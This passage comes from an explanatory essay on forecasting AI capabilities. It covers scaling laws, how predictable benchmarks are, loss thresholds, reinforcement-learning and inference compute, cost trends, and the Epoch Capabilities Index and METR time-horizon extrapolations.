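OpenAI had used a similar power law to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance developed sorting by difficulty into a full method. They group a benchmark's questions by how small models perform on them, discard the groups that show no usable trend, extrapolate the rest, and convert the result into a score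 for the whole benchmark.

These methods all require a developer to train a series of similar models. An outsider can instead fit a curve to published scores. Epoch AI tested this in 2023 by fitting curves to the scores of models trained with less compute and comparing the forecasts with the actual scores of larger models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also used published models, but they estimated the best score a developer could reasonably expect after post-training. They took results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards, tested more than 2,000 others, and fitted an S-shaped "capability boundary" that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), and 42% for GPQA (graduate-level science).

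The measured errors come from tests of very different difficulty:

| Method | What the forecast covered | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| One curve through published scores (Epoch AI) | Ten times more compute | 6 points on a collection of tasks, 18 on single tasks |
| Two steps through loss, in the version that Krajewski and colleagues tested | Up to 6.7 times more compute | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| Direct fit to compute, from the same experiments | Up to 6.7 times more compute | 1.5 to 2.0 points |
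| Grouping questions by difficulty (ByteDance) | A model with 70 billion parameters | Under 2 points |
| Capability boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | The next few months' models, at familiar levels of compute | 2.2 points in the share of models below the boundary |

Krajewski's comparison is the most informative because both methods predicted scores for the same models. The two-step forecast did worse because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and the second curve can magnify it. The direct fit's error was 1.5 points in this comparison and averaged 2.0 points over all twelve benchmarks. On individual benchmarks, it ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

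These errors are small, but the forecasts covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which is about 14 months of progress at fivefold growth a year. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. This is sensible because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it means the method can't predict when a model will first do better than guessing. When they trained models on web text alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance however much compute they used. The forecast therefore depends on the developer keeping the same mixture of training text.

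### Boundaries that move

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a boundary fitted to one period's models still held in the next. They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the share was off by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

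That result is useful to a developer who wants to know what a given budget can achieve with current methods. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues tested the boundaries only within the range of compute they used to fit them. A small error in the share of models below a boundary also doesn't guarantee a small error in any one model's score.

Mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues compared the earliest and latest models in their data, which span 2022 to 2026. They estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training probably accounts for much of the difference between these gains. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far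 below it on MATH, which suggests that later training improves problem-solving much more than knowledge.

A forecast based on compute alone could therefore be badly wrong in mathematics. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. A single curve fitted to all the periods together gives an attainable score of 54% on the same problems for that amount of compute.

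Leaked test questions could also raise scores over time. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared results on a 2025 mathematics competition with results on older problems, looking for models that did suspiciously well on the competition after its questions became public. They found no clear sign of this among 90 results but could not rule out a modest effect.

### Tasks with no usable trend

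Good forecasts on popular benchmarks may make tasks in general look more predictable than they are. Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably, following a linear trend. On the other 28, scores worsened as loss fell, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend. The tasks came from an earlier project by Gadre and colleagues, who trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

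A trend can reverse after holding for several generations of models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives the example of "hindsight neglect", a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse than the models before it.

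How well loss predicts performance on a task also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web data, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. The two groups had the same scores when matched by their loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 scored much higher when the groups were matched by their loss on computer code. One likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little, so training on RedPajama made models better at predicting code without making them better at HellaSwag. Ord suspects a similar distortion in OpenAI's loss figures, which were measured on code.

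Small differences in a test can also change the result. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in another project, which trained its models somewhat differently and used a different number of answer options. That project found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues disagree with Krajewski and colleagues partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so an S-shaped curve failed their test, while Krajewski's formula allows for one. Many of Gadre's models were also small enough to score near chance on hard tasks, and Krajewski and colleagues excluded such results. Both findings support the rule that a developer should check for a trend on a specific task before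 relying on it. Lourie and colleagues attribute the problem to current practice and think better techniques may solve it. In their later paper, they say that choosing the metric carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

### Naming an ability in advance

All these methods require a test that someone can score, and most require smaller models that already do better than chance. Neither exists for an ability that no model has shown. This matters for OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on development. Aubard (2026) introduces the proposal in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* by asking how to know that a model has crossed a threshold before testing it on any specific task.

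The record so far pairs only a few levels of loss with abilities:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Scored in about the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam, by OpenAI's estimate |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Scored in about the top tenth on the same exam |
| About 0.76 | Not named | Began to produce new mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None announced | Further major abilities, which OpenAI has not specified |

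gw guesses that the mathematical results came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased model with the same pretraining, and that this model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports what an internal version of Astra had done before its release. According to OpenAI, the tokens it needed to find solutions to the ten problems would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of another of its models.

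OpenAI published the link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics after the mathematics had appeared. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's programming score from much smaller models, so Yudkowsky's complaint, quoted by Mowshowitz, that nobody had foreseen such links is not true of every ability. Yudkowsky does seem to be right about new mathematics. Smaller models had solved no comparable problems, so forecasters had no rising score to extrapolate.

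The average loss is little help in predicting performance on tasks because it doesn't show which predictions improved. Suppose that one token in every thousand is a decisive step in an argument, such as the choice of which quantity to bound. If a model raises the probability of the right choice at those points from 1% to 50%, its average loss falls by (ln 50)/1,000, or about 0.004, which is about two months of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. The loss would fall by the same amount if the probability of every token rose by 0.4% of its previous value, which might change nothing that a user would notice.

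The loss at which an ability appears can also shift. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not lower the loss. But this reasoning, which developers strengthen through reinforcement learning, helps models a great deal with mathematics. With better post-training, a later model might therefore show at a loss of 0.80 an ability that OpenAI first saw at 0.76.

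Scores rose at a fixed loss in the open models Ivanov measured, which is evidence of such a shift. His formula used only a model's loss and release date, yet it accounted for 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. But he fitted the formula to the same 19 models it describes, and a general score doesn't measure particular abilities separately. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

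Pachocki does name one future ability. According to Lorica's summary, he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training AI models, like the one in mathematics, as early as 2027. This prediction is specific enough to check roughly, but it gives a year rather than a level of loss.

The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is much harder to test, because almost any impressive result from a model in that range would seem to confirm it. OpenAI could make it testable by publishing a list of unsolved tasks before training such a model, along with its estimate of the model's chance of completing each one. It could also measure how much probability its existing models assign to the key steps of recent human proofs that were not in their training data. A steady rise in that probability from model to model would be an early sign of progress on problems that none of them could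 yet solve.

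## Computing power spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

Until late 2024, a leading model's pretraining compute was close to its total training compute, so forecasters could ignore the rest. OpenAI then released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which it trains with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. A model's performance now also depends on how much compute the developer uses for RL and how much the model uses to answer each question.

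Pretraining loss does not reflect the computing power used for reinforcement learning or for answering. GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 on OpenAI's code, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives GPT-4o a score of 128, and a table from Epoch AI gives o3 147, still a gap of 19 points.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point of o3's 22-point gain. To gain 22 points through loss alone, OpenAI would have needed to lower loss by about 0.06, which would take nearly three years at its pace before 2026. A rate based on two models is very rough, but no plausible rate would explain o3's gain. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. We can't tell from the scores how much came from the training itself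 and how much from o3's longer answers.

### Learning from checked answers

RL is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer, as with a numerical solution or code that must pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. The training program draws a batch of problems, 48 in most of their experiments.
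2. The model writes 16 separate answers to each problem, each with its own chain of thought.
3. A checker gives every answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program subtracts the problem's average reward from each answer's reward to get the answer's "advantage".
5. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

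Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore leave such problems out of the calculation, and they permanently remove any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

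The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success falls below 2%. Better pretraining can therefore make RL more productive by increasing the number of problems the model sometimes solves. The feedback is also much sparser than in pretraining, where every token provides a correction. In most of these experiments, a single reward covered an answer of up to about 14,000 tokens.

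### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A trained model can use extra compute to write a longer chain of thought, in which it checks its steps and tries other approaches. The gains usually shrink as the answer grows. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) plotted the scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics problems against the logarithm of the number of tokens and found roughly a straight line. Answers about 30 times as long scored 28 percentage points higher, a gain of nearly 6 points for each doubling in length. Such trends can be regular enough to extrapolate. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately extrapolated the error rate on a mathematics competition to longer chains of thought.

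The model can also try the same problem several times. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
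| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts can turn a very unreliable model into one that nearly always finds a solution, but a benchmark average is not enough to predict how much they will help. A model that averages 10% may have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case 100 attempts at each will solve almost all of them. It may instead always solve the same tenth of the problems and never the others, in which case extra attempts add nothing.

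The developer also needs a way to find the right answer among the attempts, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Without one, the developer can take the most common answer, but this helps only if the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time. With more attempts, the most common answer becomes more likely to be that wrong one.

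### A saturating curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues looked for an RL counterpart to the scaling laws of pretraining. They fitted the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute spent on RL, *R*₀ the pass rate at the start, and *A* the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. These invented values show its shape for a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with *B* = 2 and *C*_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour):

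| GPU-hours of RL | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 45% |
| 4,000 | 54% |
| 8,000 | 58.2% |
| 16,000 | 59.5% |

Late in the reinforcement learning run, each doubling of compute cuts the gap between the score and its ceiling to about a quarter of what it was, much as the reducible loss shrinks by a power law in pretraining. But this ceiling can be far below a perfect score, and it depends on the training recipe.

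The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps. To test a forecast, they fitted the curve to the early part of a run and compared it with the rest. For their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours successfully predicted the results up to 45,000. From three repeats of the same recipe, they estimated a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

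This is a more modest achievement than forecasting pretraining loss. The forecasts covered a two- to threefold increase in compute, while Marin's loss forecast covered a 300-fold increase. They also extended a run already in progress, so a developer would have to use a third to half of the planned compute before getting the forecast. The formula holds the model and its training problems fixed, so it cannot predict how much RL would improve the next base model. In these experiments, the larger model had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

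The curves are more useful for comparing training recipes. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and training on larger batches each slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A developer who compared only early scores would have chosen the worse option in both cases.

### Tests of these laws in 2026

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Khatri's S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the pattern Meta reported for its Muse Spark model. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over those first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while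 the run that also included programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. A good early fit therefore may not show whether a ceiling is near.

Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri's main tests used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

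RL forecasts can cover a larger range if researchers choose a suitable measure. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they had every pair of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it about four times in five.

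Zheng and colleagues checked their laws at 10 times the compute of the small experiments and used them to plan a run with 100 times as much. That run performed about as predicted and set a record in Craftax, one of the games. However, they argue that no such law holds for every RL environment. In Craftax, the best model size generally grew with compute, but not always. An RL agent's actions determine what data it sees next, so its progress can stall in ways that don't occur in training on a fixed body of text.

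### New solutions or more frequent ones

If RL only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the base model limits what further RL can achieve. Researchers can test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems that models solved in one attempt and in 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, RL usually raised the share solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved in 1,024.

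This can happen in a simple hypothetical case. A base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one.

The opposite also occurs. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can produce both results just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

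They also sorted answers to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for its base model, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that RL creates new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

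### Ord's case that the gains are costly

Early gains from RL required little additional compute because developers started with so little RL. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from a Chinese company, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total training compute by only a third. A second tenfold increase would have multiplied the total by 3.5, and another after that by 8. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At that rate, further increases in RL will soon require large increases in total compute.

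Ord also argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the previous version of Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model, and separated the gain at equal answer length from the further gain that longer answers allowed:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
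|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The comparison covers one pair of models from one company. It is good evidence of where the computing power goes, but it understates RL's contribution, because RL taught the model to use such long answers productively.

Ord also thinks further RL gives poor returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains his reasoning, which relies on a chart OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI calls the evidence thin because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the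 chart has few points. Better methods can change the rate. In Khatri's experiments, performance improved more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with a common older one.

The rise in METR's time horizon could also depend on increased spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated an hourly rate by dividing the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. From a METR chart, he estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as METR's human engineers. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models in the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continues, practical use will fall further behind the time horizon, which will measure what AI can do regardless of cost.

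Ord calls this moderate evidence and warns that the chart covers few models. METR estimated the cost of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, so the true costs may be several times lower.

### Replies on cost

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a rising cost per task may just reflect larger tasks. Suppose a person charges $120 an hour, and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40, the cost per task has risen eightfold but is still 4% of the human price. AI can keep progressing in this way without becoming less competitive. If the eight-hour task costs $400 instead, the model's cost as a share of the human price has risen tenfold to 42%, and another tenfold increase would make the model about four times as expensive as a person.

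Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use made-up data, so they illustrate the question but are not evidence for an answer. METR's public data support Redwood's view. When leading models succeed at tasks near their time horizon, they do so for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and this share has not risen as models have improved. Successful runs may be unusually cheap, so the 3% figure is less reliable than the finding that the share has not risen.

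Ord's method probably also exaggerates the hourly cost. The budget in METR's chart is the maximum a model may spend on any task, and some of the tasks that raise the model's horizon are much longer than that horizon. Dividing a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a two-hour horizon doubles the apparent hourly cost.

The capability scores support the same conclusion. OpenAI's "Pro" versions use more compute on each answer, but o3-pro scored only 0.5 points above o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 above GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 11 points above o3-pro, which was released nine months earlier. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, and GPT-5.4 Pro may also use more compute per answer than o3-pro. But because the Pro versions gained so little, extra compute per answer is unlikely to have produced the 11 points alone.

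The price of an expensive new ability soon falls. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the total cost. At the rates Epoch AI estimated, an ability that first costs ten times what customers will pay would become affordable in 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and tend to be less robust elsewhere.

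Because prices fall, the problem Ord describes amounts to a delay between the first demonstration of an ability and its widespread use. The delay would grow only if each new ability started out more expensive relative to human labour than the last, and METR's data show no such trend so far. Ord's point about the early phase of RL, when it used little compute, is stronger because it follows from arithmetic. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, developers can no longer multiply it by ten without greatly increasing total training compute.

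### Tasks that are hard to check

Essays, business plans and much scientific judgement have no equivalent of a proof checker. A developer can ask people or another model to grade the answers, but these graders can make mistakes. Suppose a model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and a grader accepts every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts 10 good answers and about 50 bad ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are good. Making more attempts does not improve that share. RL with the same grader would reinforce about five bad answers for every good one.

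Some tasks also depend on knowledge that reasoning cannot supply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor (quoted in Willison, 2024) gave the example of translation into a language with little training text. A model that has never seen the language's idioms cannot work them out by thinking longer. It could look them up with a good dictionary and the tools to use it, but then the improvement would come mainly from the new information.

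RL on checkable tasks can improve performance on other tasks, but not reliably. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other benchmarks one model got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not bring broad improvement. These models had only 12 and 14 billion parameters and trained briefly on a narrow set of tasks. Leading companies have since extended RL well beyond mathematics and programming.

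The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is therefore better evidence of progress on checkable tasks than on others. Every benchmark in the index needs a scoring rule, so the gap does not measure how much better o3 is at work that nobody can reliably score.

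## Extrapolating measured capability, and how past forecasts did

A forecaster who predicts loss from compute, and then task performance from loss, can miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. Many forecasters instead plot each new leading model's score on a measure of general capability against its release date and extend the line. This method doesn't need figures for compute or loss, which companies rarely publish. But it assumes that money, chips, better methods and reinforcement learning will together keep producing the same rate of progress.

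### One scale for many benchmarks

Scores on a single benchmark are hard to extrapolate for long because they start near zero and end near the maximum, where leading models are too close together to tell apart. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that the trend can continue after leading models approach the maximum on any one of them.

The underlying model comes from educational testing. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI:

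*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

*P* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply *P* rises as θ passes *b*. The ECI applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known scores. Some scores can be missing, as long as enough models have been tested on both the easy and the hard benchmarks. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

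Three invented benchmarks show how scores relate to ability:

| Ability | Easy (*b* = 130, *a* = 0.1) | Hard (*b* = 160, *a* = 0.1) | Sharp (*b* = 150, *a* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% | 99.8% |

Raising the index from 160 to 170 adds 3 points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one, while the sharp benchmark goes from almost complete failure to almost complete success between 140 and 160. The index can therefore rise in a straight line while benchmark scores stall or jump. Equal steps in the index multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but they may not add equal amounts of usefulness.

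### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon relies on a similar curve, but it measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve equivalent to

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's time horizon, and *k* how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. A model with a horizon of five hours and a *k* of 0.86 completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour. So a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do anything a person does in under five hours.

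This curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. It rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could therefore lengthen a model's time horizon a lot within the 2-to-30-minute range. Recent growth has been above that range, from an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025 to about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling roughly every four months.

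The human times are uncertain too, especially where few people tried a task or nobody finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but its slope stays the same.

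An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary engineer would need, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Doubling every seven months or every three and a half

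If a horizon of *h* doubles every *d* months, it reaches *h* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours at the beginning of 2026, METR's original doubling time and the faster one for recent models give these forecasts:

| End of | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 hours | 54 hours | 3.3 |
| 2027 | 54 hours | 580 hours, or 3.5 months of full-time work | 11 |
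| 2028 | 180 hours, or about a month of full-time work | 6,200 hours, or about 3 years of full-time work | 35 |

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, made a forecast between the two lines. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts her January 14 prediction that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

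In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about one working week, or 40 hours, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The faster line gives 41 hours for late November and the slower one gives 14. The faster line was clearly closer, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess.

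*METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would fall back to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Faisal's figure shows no sign of that slowdown.

### Time or compute as the predictor

Time predicts capability only because it stands in for compute, methods and money, which have all grown together. An informal analysis on LessWrong, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times as much compute went with a horizon about five times as long. Compute accounted for 73% of the variation, but release date was the better predictor, which surprised the author. A fit to four GPT models alone had less scatter but gave only a 3.2-fold increase in horizon for the same increase in compute.

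With compute growing fivefold a year, the first estimate implies that time horizons double every 7.4 months, almost exactly METR's old trend. Time horizons have grown tenfold a year since 2024, which would have required compute to grow about 28-fold a year by the same estimate, or over 90-fold by the GPT-only estimate.

The main weakness is that the estimated effect of compute includes the effects of everything that improved alongside it. For example, Qwen2 72B used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. Epoch AI also had no compute estimates for o1 and o3, which are among the models that changed the trend. The author nonetheless extended the line to tasks that would take a person 100 years and estimated that they would require about 10³⁵ FLOP. Between Grok 4's compute and that figure, the predictions from the two estimated slopes diverge by a factor of more than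 30.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared time and compute more carefully. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted curves to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of later leading models on six benchmarks. Some methods went straight from compute or date to the score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, or a single factor that captures most of the variation across benchmarks. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

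| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the best predictor for leading models, though the test included few of them, so the differences are noisy. When Pimpale and colleagues included models of every rank, predictions from compute had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release date. Companies release small and large models in the same month, and release date doesn't distinguish between them. Leading models all use about as much compute as their developers can afford, so differences in compute are less useful for predicting their capability, while release date also reflects improvements in methods. Release date's advantage for leading models depends on the usual growth in compute continuing.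 If chip production limited the largest training runs, a forecast based on date would not account for the slowdown.

### One acceleration or several

The two doubling times differ because the pace changed, and a forecaster needs to know whether it is still changing. In its April 2026 test, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The eight curves were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that keep getting steeper. The steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked the predictions against the following six months of results, then added the next result and repeated the process.

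The pair of separate lines predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The WeirdML V2 index showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

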